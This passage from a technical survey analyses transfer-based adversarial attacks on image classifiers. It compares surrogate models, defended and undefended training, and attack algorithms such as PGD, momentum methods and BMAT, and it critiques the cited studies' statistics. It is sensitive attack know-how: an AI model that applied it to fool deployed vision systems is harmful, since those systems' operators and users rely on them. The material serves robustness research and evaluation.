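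The experiment used support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks to tell apart pictures of the digits 8 and 9, with a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each model. The target and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 pictures, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. For every learning algorithm, the strongly regularised version was the better surrogate. Attacks made with surrogates trained on only 1,180 pictures, a fifth of the data, transferred about as well.

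They therefore advise using a low-complexity surrogate for evasion attacks. The comparison holds only within one learning algorithm, where complexity mostly depends on how strongly the training penalises a jagged fit, so the advice doesn't amount to using a small network. The evidence also comes from small models on two-class problems, including a repeat of the test on Android malware, so it provides little direct evidence about ImageNet networks. They also found that fooling a strongly regularised surrogate took a larger, more visible perturbation, and this does matter for ImageNet networks.

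### Where the linear approximation fails

The approximation is good when the perturbation is tiny or the target's loss has little curvature, but neither is a safe assumption for a deep network with perturbations of 8/255 or 16/255. The gradient at the original image can differ greatly from the gradient where the attack ends. A multi-step attack also does not simply follow the surrogate's first gradient.

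The perturbation must also be large enough to overcome the margin before a rise in loss becomes an error. For a linear target with margin *m*, the Euclidean perturbation needed is $m/(\|g_T\|_2\cos\theta)$, which is 0.071 in the four-pixel example, compared with 0.057 for the white-box attack. Two images with equal gradients and equal alignment can need very different perturbations if their margins differ. A surrogate may therefore look good partly because the images tested have small margins.

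In some poisoning experiments by Demontis and colleagues, attacks computed on a surrogate did more damage than attacks computed on the target, even though the formula implies that no surrogate can beat the target's own gradient. Their explanation is that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a higher peak of the target's loss. The extreme case is gradient masking, where a defence flattens the loss around each image without moving the decision boundary. The target's gradient is then close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage, but an attacker with an ordinary surrogate can still push the image across the boundary.

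### Matching the target's architecture

Attackers commonly look for a surrogate with the same architecture as the target. *Defense That Attacks* supports this choice when neither model has a defence. Its experiments use four small surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The first three surrogates are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. The attack, MIG, averages the gradient over progressively brighter copies of the image and adds momentum. Epsilon is 16/255, and the test set has 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

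Among the standard surrogates, the one from the target's own family usually produces the attacks that transfer best. DenseNet121 reduces DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, while the next best surrogate leaves it at 15.1%. EfficientNet-B0 reduces EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4%, compared with 26.0% for the next best, and ViT-Tiny reduces ViT-Base to 33.9%, compared with 43.9%. The exception is MobileNetV3-Large, which keeps 21.3% accuracy under attacks from MobileNetV2 but only 5.4% under attacks from EfficientNet-B0. The paper points out that MobileNetV3 borrows design elements from EfficientNet, so a family name is a poor guide to how similar two networks are.

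The advantage of a shared architecture can disappear when one of the models has a defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50 with images computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the OPS attack fooled the standard model 2.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% with full access. Images computed on the standard ResNet-50 did better against standard networks of other architectures, fooling ConvNeXt-B 21.8% of the time, Swin-B 13.0% and ViT-B 8.2%. For this attack, a surrogate with a different architecture but the same kind of training as the target worked better.

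An attack can transfer poorly even when the surrogate closely matches the target. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 101 convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, one as the surrogate and 100 as targets. The networks had the same architecture, algorithm and training data, and differed only in their random initial weights. On average, an altered image fooled 8% of the targets. The same images fooled 74% of a set of 100 random forests, which share almost nothing with a convolutional network.

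The random forests were probably easy to fool because they are fragile, not because the surrogate resembled them. Demontis and colleagues found a tree in one of their forests that classified a digit as an 8 whenever one pixel was brighter than 0.002. Their attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the classification. An attack that changes every pixel slightly will cross many such thresholds. A high transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two models are similar, unless the target also resists attacks computed on dissimilar models.

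An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture wants a surrogate whose attacks transfer to many architectures. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks made on a standard EfficientNet-B0 reduce average accuracy across the eight standard targets to 22.8%, compared with 28.5% for DenseNet121 and about 40% for both MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. MobileNetV2 is the smallest of the four, with 3.5 million parameters, so small size alone doesn't make a good surrogate.

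### Matching the target's defence

Fenaux and colleagues tested whether the surrogate should be defended when the target is defended, and undefended when it is not. They used 18 of their 181 models as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended CIFAR-10 models, and 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models. For undefended surrogates, they used the models named in each attack's original paper, or a default set if the paper named none. For defended surrogates, they ranked the models on each dataset by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks run with full access to the model, and chose the worst, the median and the best.

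The table gives the mean error under attack over the nine attacks, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Worst defended | Median defended | Best defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70% | 26.83% | 28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% | 21.28% | 20.55% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58% | 32.38% | 31.97% |
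| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% | 32.56% | 32.72% |

Matching an undefended surrogate to an undefended target, or a defended one to a defended target, works best in all four rows, but it matters much more when the target is undefended. Against undefended targets, even the best defended surrogate causes 49 points less error than an undefended one on CIFAR-10 and 25 points less on ImageNet. Against defended targets, using an undefended surrogate loses at most 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on ImageNet. This difference matters to an attacker who has to guess whether the target has a defence. The relative gain from matching is still large against defended targets. On CIFAR-10, the added error rises from 2.5 points with an undefended surrogate to 9.0 with the median defended one.

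An attacker would use the best attack, not the average one. On defended ImageNet models, the highest error from any attack is 32.0% with an undefended surrogate and 36.5% with a defended one, so matching the surrogate to the target still helps. BIA and SSAH do slightly better against these models with an undefended surrogate, but they add less than 1.5 points of error with either type of surrogate.

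LGV is another exception. On undefended CIFAR-10 targets it reaches 95.5% error with the most robust surrogate, close to its 98.4% with an undefended one, while no other attack exceeds 33% with any defended surrogate. LGV first trains the surrogate further with a high learning rate. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this undoes the adversarial training, so the surrogate is no longer really defended when the attack uses it. This is plausible, but they did not measure the surrogate's robustness after the extra training.

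They also tested whether attacks from more robust surrogates transfer better to defended targets. They drew one defended CIFAR-10 model at random from each tenth of the robustness ranking and used it to attack all the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the nine attacks, and they concluded that robustness "matters little". The test is too small to support that conclusion. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also did not cover undefended targets.

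### A conflicting result on undefended targets

*Defense That Attacks* also finds that defended surrogates are better against defended targets, but it finds them better against undefended targets too. The paper reports the target's accuracy under attack, averaged over 32 pairs of surrogate and target in each row below. Its appendix gives each target's accuracy on the same photographs without an attack, so the added error and the share of the original accuracy lost can be calculated.

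| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Added error | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 points | 80% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 points | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 points | 25% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 points | 58% |

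The paper treats the 13.16% as its most striking result and infers from it that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to attacks made on one another. The clean accuracies weaken this argument. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates leave the defended targets 13.4 points less accurate than the standard targets, but the defended targets were already 14.0 points less accurate before the attack, so the added error is practically the same. There is still a case for a shared weakness if the right measure is the share of accuracy lost, because the defended targets started with lower accuracy and lost a larger share of it.

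Clean accuracy doesn't affect the main conflict, however, because both kinds of surrogate attack the same targets, so the targets' original mistakes cancel when the surrogates are compared. Against standard targets, adversarial training improves the surrogates by 6.3 points on average, and the adversarially trained version does better in 27 of the 32 pairs. Three of the five exceptions are pairs from the same family: DenseNet121 against DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 against EfficientNet-B7 and ViT-Tiny against ViT-Base. But Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates did better by 25 points on ImageNet.

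| | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | *Defense That Attacks* |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Attack algorithms | Nine | MIG |
| Undefended surrogates | Named in the attacks' papers, or a default set | Four small networks |
| Defended surrogates | Three public models | The same four architectures, adversarially trained at 2/255 |
| Clean accuracy of undefended targets | 75.8% | 78.3% |
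| Clean accuracy of defended targets | 71.7% | 64.3% |

The algorithm is probably not the main reason. All nine attacks in the larger study did better with an undefended surrogate against undefended ImageNet targets. MIG was not among the nine and could behave differently from all of them, but that would be surprising.

The choice of architectures may explain some of it. *Defense That Attacks* compares two versions of the same network, which isolates the effect of training. Fenaux and colleagues compare undefended surrogates, often chosen by the attacks' designers, with defended ones chosen by rank. Architecture can matter as much as training. Against standard targets, the standard EfficientNet-B0 is a better surrogate than the adversarially trained versions of DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. If the undefended surrogates happened to have architectures better suited to transfer, that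 could account for several of the 25 points, but hardly all.

Epsilon is the most likely explanation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked systems that answer questions about pictures, varying the image encoder and keeping the language model fixed. With three robust encoders as surrogates, the images caused errors in a system with CLIP, a standard encoder, at most 2.4% of the time at 4/255 and 28% to 31% of the time at 16/255. The white-box success rate on CLIP barely changed, from 35.0% to 39.6%. Robust surrogates therefore went from about a twentieth of the white-box success rate to about three quarters of it. The experiment included only one standard encoder, so it cannot show whether another standard encoder would have done better as a surrogate than the robust ones.

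This fits what Demontis and colleagues saw with strongly regularised surrogates, which needed larger perturbations. A robust model has learned to ignore small changes to texture, so an attack on it has to alter features that survive them. *Defense That Attacks* illustrates this with pictures of an ostrich. The adversarially trained DenseNet121 relies on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relies on feathers and patches of background. Other networks probably use the head and legs too, but a perturbation of 4/255 may be too faint to disguise them. The paper doesn't test whether attacks transfer better between models that rely on the same parts of an image.

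The strength of the adversarial training also differs. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against perturbations of only 2/255, and an attack with full access at 4/255 makes them misclassify 79% to 88% of the images they had classified correctly. At the same epsilon, the robust ResNet-50 that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used misclassified 32% of such images, although they used fewer attack steps and easier images. A slightly robust surrogate might have the advantages of both standard and robust networks, with a smoother loss than a standard network's and attack directions that work with small perturbations. Neither of the two conflicting studies varied the training strength systematically. Training copies of the same networks at 0, 2 and 4/255, then attacking both kinds of target at several epsilons, would separate these explanations.

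Until then, a defended surrogate is the better choice against a defended target. Against an undefended target, an undefended surrogate is the better choice at 4/255 or 8/255. At 16/255, a lightly adversarially trained copy of the same network may do somewhat better, but a good algorithm can make a larger difference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues fooled standard networks 78.5% of the time at 16/255 with plain PGD and a robust Swin-B surrogate, and 95.5% of the time with OPS and a standard ConvNeXt-B.

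### Transfer from robust to standard models and back

Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better from robust to standard models than from standard to robust ones. The gradient-alignment account predicts at least part of this asymmetry, because standard targets have larger gradients and are easier to fool with any perturbation. The question is whether any of the asymmetry remains after controlling for this difference between targets.

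Their tests on the two ResNet-50s allow a partial answer. At 4/255, the robust surrogate has a higher raw success rate than the standard one for six of seven attacks and ties on OPS. With PGD, for example, the rate is 5.6% from the robust surrogate and 0.4% from the standard one. PGD still transfers better from the robust surrogate when these rates are divided by the target's white-box rate, which gives 0.056 and 0.012. But this normalisation reverses the order for three of the seven attacks, puts the standard surrogate ahead on OPS, and leaves another attack practically tied. These ratios aren't reliable either, because one of the denominators is only 2%. On this pair of networks, much of the asymmetry may come from the standard model being easier to fool.

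The question-answering systems provide better evidence, because their white-box success rates are similar at a perturbation size of 16/255: 39.6% for CLIP and 33% to 36% for the robust encoders. Images computed on the robust encoders fool the CLIP system about 30% of the time, while images computed on CLIP fool the robust-encoder systems less than 1% of the time. CLIP's fragility cannot explain a difference that large.

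Their explanation is that a standard model reacts to changes almost anywhere in the image, while a robust one reacts mainly to changes in the parts that show the object. Most of a perturbation computed on a standard model then falls on pixels that have little effect on a robust target. To test this, they reduced each gradient to a map that marks every colour value as positive, negative or insensitive, and compared the maps by cosine similarity. The maps of two robust classifiers resemble each other, while those of a robust and a standard classifier have almost no similarity. This supports the idea that robust models share sensitive regions, but it can't by itself explain why transfer is stronger in one direction, since the similarity between two maps is the same in both directions.

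### Transfer within a family of defences

If robust models are sensitive in the same places, an attacker could use a public robust model to attack a private one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues regard this as a serious risk, but the transfer rates they report for adversarially trained classifiers are modest. With a perturbation size of 4/255, images computed with PGD on one robust network fool a different robust network 5.8% of the time on average. The rate ranges from 1.4% for ResNet-50 attacks against ConvNeXt-B to 13.6% for Swin-B attacks against ViT-B.

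They give more weight to the comparison with OPS, which averages 5.9% on the same pairs. From a standard ResNet-50 to other standard networks, OPS reaches 14.3% and PGD only 2.8%. Between robust models, the simpler PGD does as well as the more sophisticated OPS, so they argue that the shared sensitivity must be what makes the attacks transfer. But as with Swin-B, OPS is a weak attack on all these robust models even with full access (4% to 17%, against 14% to 42% for PGD). That weakness may explain the similar transfer rates as much as any similarity between the models does.

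The results are much worse for purifiers, which try to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Attacks computed through one purifier based on a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in steps, were tested on eight other purifiers that use filtering, compression or diffusion. At 4/255 they succeeded 58% to 96% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks, computed without a purifier, succeeded 5% to 33% of the time against the same eight.

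In this experiment, however, the surrogate and the target used the same classifier behind the purifier, so the attacker already had the target classifier's weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this to isolate the purifier's effect, and they point out that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee success. Attacks computed through a simple averaging filter fooled the system with DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time, against 63.6% for attacks computed through the diffusion surrogate. The choice of surrogate purifier therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment didn't measure how often the attack would work against a private system whose classifier is also unknown.

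### The part played by chance

Two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and algorithm can still produce different results. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 copies of the VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random initial weights. They used two copies as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 pictures, they computed 100 perturbations on each surrogate, with identical attack settings, and checked whether matching perturbations had the same outcome.

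The two surrogates agreed in 80% of cases for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted attacks. Most of this agreement came from images that fooled no target. Without them, Katzir and Elovici report agreement of only 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. They conclude that an attacker cannot predict from laboratory tests whether a particular image will fool a particular target.

The lower figures are hard to interpret as simple agreement, because two surrogates with equal success rates would agree at least half the time even if their successes were independent. The 27% makes more sense as the number of attempts that succeeded from both surrogates divided by the number that succeeded from at least one. On that reading, about 7% of untargeted attempts succeeded from both surrogates and 20% from only one. Each surrogate would then have succeeded about 17% of the time, and if their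 successes were independent, both would have succeeded on only 3% of attempts. Chance would still play a large part, but the surrogates would have more in common than the 27% suggests.

The choice of attack also exaggerates the role of chance. The attack moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and stops very close to it, so a slight shift in the target's boundary is enough to make the image fail. An attack that uses all of epsilon to push the image far past the boundary should depend less on the random weights. The results apply to an attacker who uses minimal perturbations and gets only one attempt, but they are not a general estimate of how unpredictable transfer is.

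Attacks on some pictures also transfer much more often than attacks on others. In the digit experiment, the average transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all the altered images, but only 0.02 over different perturbations of the same picture. An attacker who can choose the picture may gain more from that choice than from replacing one surrogate with a retrained copy.

Averaging over thousands of images reduces noise, but a surrogate's random initial weights still matter when the difference between two surrogates is small. *Defense That Attacks* uses one trained copy of each surrogate, so the 3 points by which adversarial training improved EfficientNet-B0 against standard targets could be partly an accident of that training run. The same is true of the differences of about a point between the median and best defended surrogates that Fenaux and colleagues tested. Their 49-point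 gap on undefended CIFAR-10 models is far too large to be due to chance.

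## How the attack algorithm changes the result

The attack algorithm determines how a surrogate's gradient becomes an altered image. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran dozens of algorithms on the same surrogate, a ResNet-50, at an epsilon of 16/255. The average error rate across seven undefended targets ranged from 19.6% for one of the simplest algorithms to 96.5% for the best.

### One step or many

The simplest algorithm is the single gradient-sign step, known as FGSM. It moves every colour value by the full epsilon, in whichever direction raises the surrogate's loss:

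$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_S(x,y)\big)$$

This is the best possible step for a linear model. A deep network's gradient changes as the image moves, so the iterated version takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_S(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size. If a value has moved more than epsilon from the original, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ sets it back to the limit. I-FGSM starts from the original image, and projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within epsilon of it. Wang, Ge and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones.

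An example with two grey pixels is enough to show the difference. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two pixels, each limited to 0.04, or about 10/255. Suppose the surrogate's margin is 0.10 − 3*a* − *b* + 40*ab*. If the loss is the negative of the margin, its gradient is (3 − 40*b*, 1 − 40*a*).

At the original image the gradient is (3, 1). Both entries are positive, so the single step raises both pixels by 0.04. This leaves a surrogate margin of 0.004, and the attack narrowly fails. The iterated attack, with a step size of 0.03 and no random start, goes as follows:

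1. The gradient is again (3, 1), so both pixels rise by 0.03.
2. At this new point the gradient is (1.8, −0.2). The first pixel rises to 0.06, which the projection cuts to 0.04, and the second pixel falls back to 0.

The surrogate's margin is now −0.02, so the iterated attack has fooled the surrogate with the same epsilon.

### Using the whole budget or stopping at the boundary

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which raise the loss as far as they can within epsilon. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

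$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(x+\delta)\neq y$$

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) defines the best evasion of a spam filter as the one that changes the fewest words. It uses the average of this minimum to measure how hard a classifier is to evade.

Attacks that minimise the perturbation have a drawback for transfer, because nothing in the search pushes the image further once it has crossed the surrogate's decision boundary. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) describes two examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty on the margin, and the penalty is zero once the label has changed. When FAB finds an image that fools the surrogate, it moves that image part of the way back towards the original.

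Let $r_S$ and $r_T$ be the Euclidean distances from the image to the surrogate's and the target's boundaries, and θ again the angle between the two gradients. In the linear approximation, a minimum-norm attack transfers only if

$$r_S\ \ge\ \frac{r_T}{\cos\theta}$$

If an image is equally far from the surrogate's and the target's decision boundaries, the attack fails unless the two models' gradients align perfectly. Real boundaries curve, so some adversarial images will transfer even without perfect alignment.

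### Why a stronger attack on the surrogate may transfer less well

Using the whole budget doesn't guarantee transfer either. Suppose the target in the two-pixel example has a margin of 0.10 − 2*a* − 2*b*. It starts with the same margin as the surrogate but lacks the term 40*ab*.

| Attack | Change (*a*, *b*) | Surrogate's margin | Target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.10 |
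| Single step | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.004 | −0.06 |
| Iterated, two steps | (0.04, 0) | −0.020 | 0.02 |
| Iterated, three steps | (0.04, −0.03) | −0.038 | 0.08 |

The single-step attack fools the target but not the surrogate. The iterated attack fools the surrogate by a growing amount, but the target's margin recovers because the second and third steps exploit a term that only the surrogate has. The attack overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data.

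Wang, Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%, yet FGSM caused more error on all seven undefended targets. Some of this advantage may come from perturbation size, because FGSM changes every pixel value by the full epsilon, while I-FGSM can change some by less.

More steps don't necessarily make an attack more successful. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* reports PGD's success on ten targets, again with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The average is 13.4% with 10 steps, 14.1% with 20 and 13.7% with 40.

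The paper also attacks segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene, and measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. An attack called CosPGD did the most damage to the surrogate, cutting its overlap from 79.1% to 0.6%, but left one of the targets, FCN, with 10.6%. An attack with momentum did slightly less damage to the surrogate, leaving it with 1.0%, but more to FCN, leaving it with 5.6%.

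An attack that is strong on the surrogate can still transfer well. When Fenaux and colleagues used undefended surrogates to attack undefended CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack caused the second-highest error of nine attacks, but it ranked seventh in the same test on ImageNet.

### Making the perturbation less specific to the surrogate

Most transfer algorithms try to prevent this overfitting. The table gives results for some of the algorithms that Wang, Ge and colleagues tested, with the mean taken over the seven undefended targets. (The averages they print also include the surrogate and five defences.)

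| Attack | Main idea | Error on the surrogate | Mean error on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full step | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | Momentum and nearby gradients | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| MEF | Search for a flat region of high loss | 99.3% | 86.7% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 50.9% |
| Admix | Mixing in other images | 100.0% | 61.1% |
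| BSR | Shuffling and rotating blocks | 99.0% | 84.5% |
| OPS | Random operations and perturbations | 99.8% | 96.5% |
| FIA | Disrupting important features | 98.0% | 39.4% |
| BFA | Disrupting features other models share | 98.4% | 80.7% |

All the iterated attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate says practically nothing about which of them will transfer.

**Momentum and gradient averaging.** MI-FGSM accumulates the gradients from successive steps and follows the sign of the total:

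$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\ell_S(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell_S(x_t,y)\|_1}$$

The decay factor μ sets the weight of earlier gradients, and the division gives every step's gradient the same total size. In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first two scaled gradients are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.9, −0.1), which add up to (1.65, 0.15). The second pixel therefore keeps rising, and the attack ends at (0.04, 0.04), where it fools the target. A third step would make the second entry negative, so momentum only delays the overfitting here.

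VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient by adding the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the current point. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' formula, the gradient and the correction sum to the neighbourhood average, so the attack follows a direction that works at many nearby points. VNI-FGSM applies the same correction to a version of momentum that takes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, in the accumulated direction.

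Other methods look for a region where the loss is high all around the altered image, because a broad region is more likely than a narrow peak to overlap with one where the target model also fails. RAP first finds the small extra change that lowers the surrogate's loss the most, then adjusts the perturbation so that the loss stays high even with that change. PGN penalises steep gradients, and MEF samples the neighbourhood for the points that are worst for the attack.

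**Random input transformations.** DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. A perturbation that depends on the exact position of a few pixels then fails even on the surrogate, so the search tends to find one that still works after these changes. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that such local changes improve transfer more than transformations of the whole image.

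The same transformation can help against one kind of target and hurt against another. TIM computes the gradient for shifted copies of the image, in practice by blurring the gradient. It averages 31.1% on the undefended targets, slightly below MI-FGSM, but reaches 32.3% against the purifier DiffPure, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM.

**Objectives on internal features.** The usual loss depends only on the surrogate's final output, which a perturbation can change by exploiting quirks of the last layers. FIA instead suppresses middle-layer features that matter for recognising the object. It estimates their importance from the average gradient over several randomly masked copies of the image.

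The results depend heavily on this estimate. RPA keeps the same approach but masks the copies in patches of various sizes, which raises the mean error from 39.4% to 65.3%. BFA is designed to separate features that only the surrogate uses from those other models are likely to share, and it performs better still.

**Changes to the surrogate's weights.** An attacker can also alter the surrogate, as LGV does with its extra training. BMAT, the 2026 method in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization*, changes both the weights and the starting point of the attack:

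1. It takes a few joint steps in which the perturbation moves to raise the loss and the surrogate's weights move to lower it. The perturbation therefore has to work against a model that is adapting to it.
2. It tests the result on a second model and adjusts the starting perturbation to raise that model's loss.
3. After repeating this, it restores the original weights and runs an ordinary iterated attack from the starting point it has found.

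Comparing BMAT with plain PGD may be unfair, since BMAT uses a second model and plain PGD uses only one. The BMAT paper therefore includes a test that replaces the second model with randomly varied copies of the surrogate. In this test, BMAT still raises average success on the ten targets from 13.4% to 18.9%. Nearly half of the gain comes from one target, MobileNet, where success rises from 36.6% to 63.2%.

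**Trained perturbation generators.** A generator is a network that, once trained, produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Most of the computation happens during training, which suits an attacker with many images to alter. CDTP trains its generator on images such as paintings or cartoons, and the perturbations still work on ImageNet photographs. However, a generator does not run a new search for each image, and the evidence that it works against defended models is weak. Fenaux and colleagues found that CDTP added only 0.9 points of error on defended ImageNet models with the median defended surrogate.

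### The ranking changes with the target

The nine attacks in the study by Fenaux and colleagues cover most of these families. The table gives error under attack. It uses undefended surrogates for undefended targets and the median defended surrogate for defended targets. Epsilon is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended |
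|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 98.43% | 18.65% | 63.13% | 30.88% |
| AutoAttack | 96.57% | 25.05% | 51.23% | 33.09% |
| Admix | 96.26% | 27.84% | 71.09% | 35.95% |
| PGN | 95.40% | 28.30% | 65.66% | 36.00% |
| OPS | 87.59% | 22.40% | 67.96% | 35.11% |
| VNI-FGSM | 85.55% | 29.47% | 58.16% | 36.41% |
| CDTP | 81.76% | 13.93% | 63.21% | 29.25% |
| BIA | 45.88% | 13.11% | 50.54% | 28.14% |
| SSAH | 9.26% | 12.80% | 25.86% | 28.19% |
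| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |

On CIFAR-10, LGV ranks first against undefended models and sixth against defended ones, while VNI-FGSM goes from sixth to first. The bottom three attacks are the same in both rankings, but the order of the top six is nearly reversed. LGV's drop is consistent with the suspicion that its extra training removes the surrogate's robustness.

The differences between algorithms also vary in size. On defended ImageNet models, the four best attacks are within 1.3 points of each other, so the choice among them hardly matters. On undefended ImageNet models, Admix leads AutoAttack by 20 points. Admix is the safest choice in this table, since it's never more than 2.2 points behind the best attack.

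The attacks in the two undefended columns did not all use the same surrogates, so a low figure there may partly reflect a poor surrogate. The defended columns show the effect of the algorithm better, because every attack in a column used the same surrogate.

OPS does worse than Admix in all four columns, but beats it by 35 points in the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Different surrogates could explain this on the undefended targets, but OPS also does worse when both attacks use the same defended surrogate. OPS may benefit more than Admix from the larger epsilon in the other study, or the two studies' code may differ. Running both attacks with the same code at several epsilons would show which explanation is right.

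### Which components of an attack matter

Two named attacks usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them reveals little about why one is better. Sheatsley and colleagues split eight well-known attacks into components and recombined them. The components were four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient by feature, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables that keeps pixel values valid. Every combination of these gives 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

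They ran all 576 attacks on seven datasets, three of them image datasets, against both standard and adversarially trained models. For each attack, they plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and compared the curve with that of an imaginary attack that matches the best of them at every perturbation size. They ranked an attack higher if the area between the two curves was smaller.

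No attack was best in every setting, and the rankings changed with the norm, the dataset and the model's training. In one test on handwritten digits under the Euclidean norm, the ten best attacks on a standard model had a median rank of 445 on the adversarially trained model. An operator who tests a defended model with the attacks that worked best on an undefended one may therefore badly overestimate the defended model's robustness.

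To find out which components were responsible, Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 hypotheses, such as "cross-entropy is better than the Carlini-Wagner loss on this dataset". About 90% of the differences were statistically significant. These are some of the results among the significant ones:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Change of variables | Worse in all 86 comparisons |
| Random start | Better in 51 of 83 |
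| No weighting by feature | Better in 131 of 187 |
| Adam as the optimiser | Better in about half of 503 |
| No loss function, using the logit directly | Better in 224 of 472 |

These counts show how often a component won, not by how much. With so many paired results, even a weak tendency is statistically significant. In one of the significant comparisons, cross-entropy beat the Carlini-Wagner loss in only 61% of pairs. The evidence against the change of variables is strong, but a random start alone is unlikely to help an attacker much.

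Adversarial training changed the results for some attack components far more than for others. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat a loss based on the ratio of logit differences in 96% of paired comparisons, 45 percentage points more than on standard models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack works better when it uses the same loss as the model's adversarial training.

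All of these attacks had full access to the model, and Sheatsley and colleagues left transfer to future work. A component that helps find a small perturbation on one model may well make that perturbation more specific to the model, so a transfer attacker can't rely on the study to choose components.

### Faulty code and unequal compute

Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks. The benchmark scores each attack on optimality, which measures how close it comes to the best result any tested attack achieved at each perturbation size. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice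 of loss function, and they also found code that crashed under certain conditions.

That drop is larger than most claimed differences between algorithms. The benchmark covers only direct attacks on the tested model, so it doesn't measure how much faulty code affects transfer. But a transfer experiment that uses the same libraries will have the same faults.

Unequal compute can also distort a comparison between attacks. Some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, so the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues gives every attack the same limit on passes through the network. A limit on steps would not equalize compute, because VMI-FGSM samples several nearby points at each step and therefore needs many more gradients than MI-FGSM for the same number of steps.

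The number of gradients an attack computes can change how it ranks, as RAP shows. In the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which does not equalise that number, RAP succeeds 58.4% of the time on average against the seven undefended targets, and I-FGSM 19.6%. The BMAT paper limits each attack to 40 backward passes, each of which produces a gradient. Under that limit, RAP succeeds 5.4% of the time, PGD 8.0% and BMAT 15.0%. RAP overtakes PGD only with 400 passes, when it reaches 9.7%.

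The same paper doesn't match running times in every comparison. It compares BMAT with a combination of DIM and momentum, which succeeds 39.5% of the time and takes 0.35 seconds. The faster, single-surrogate version of BMAT succeeds 46.5% of the time but takes 1.49 seconds. An attacker with a few valuable images would accept the extra time for those 7 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't show how well the simpler attack would do with four times the compute.

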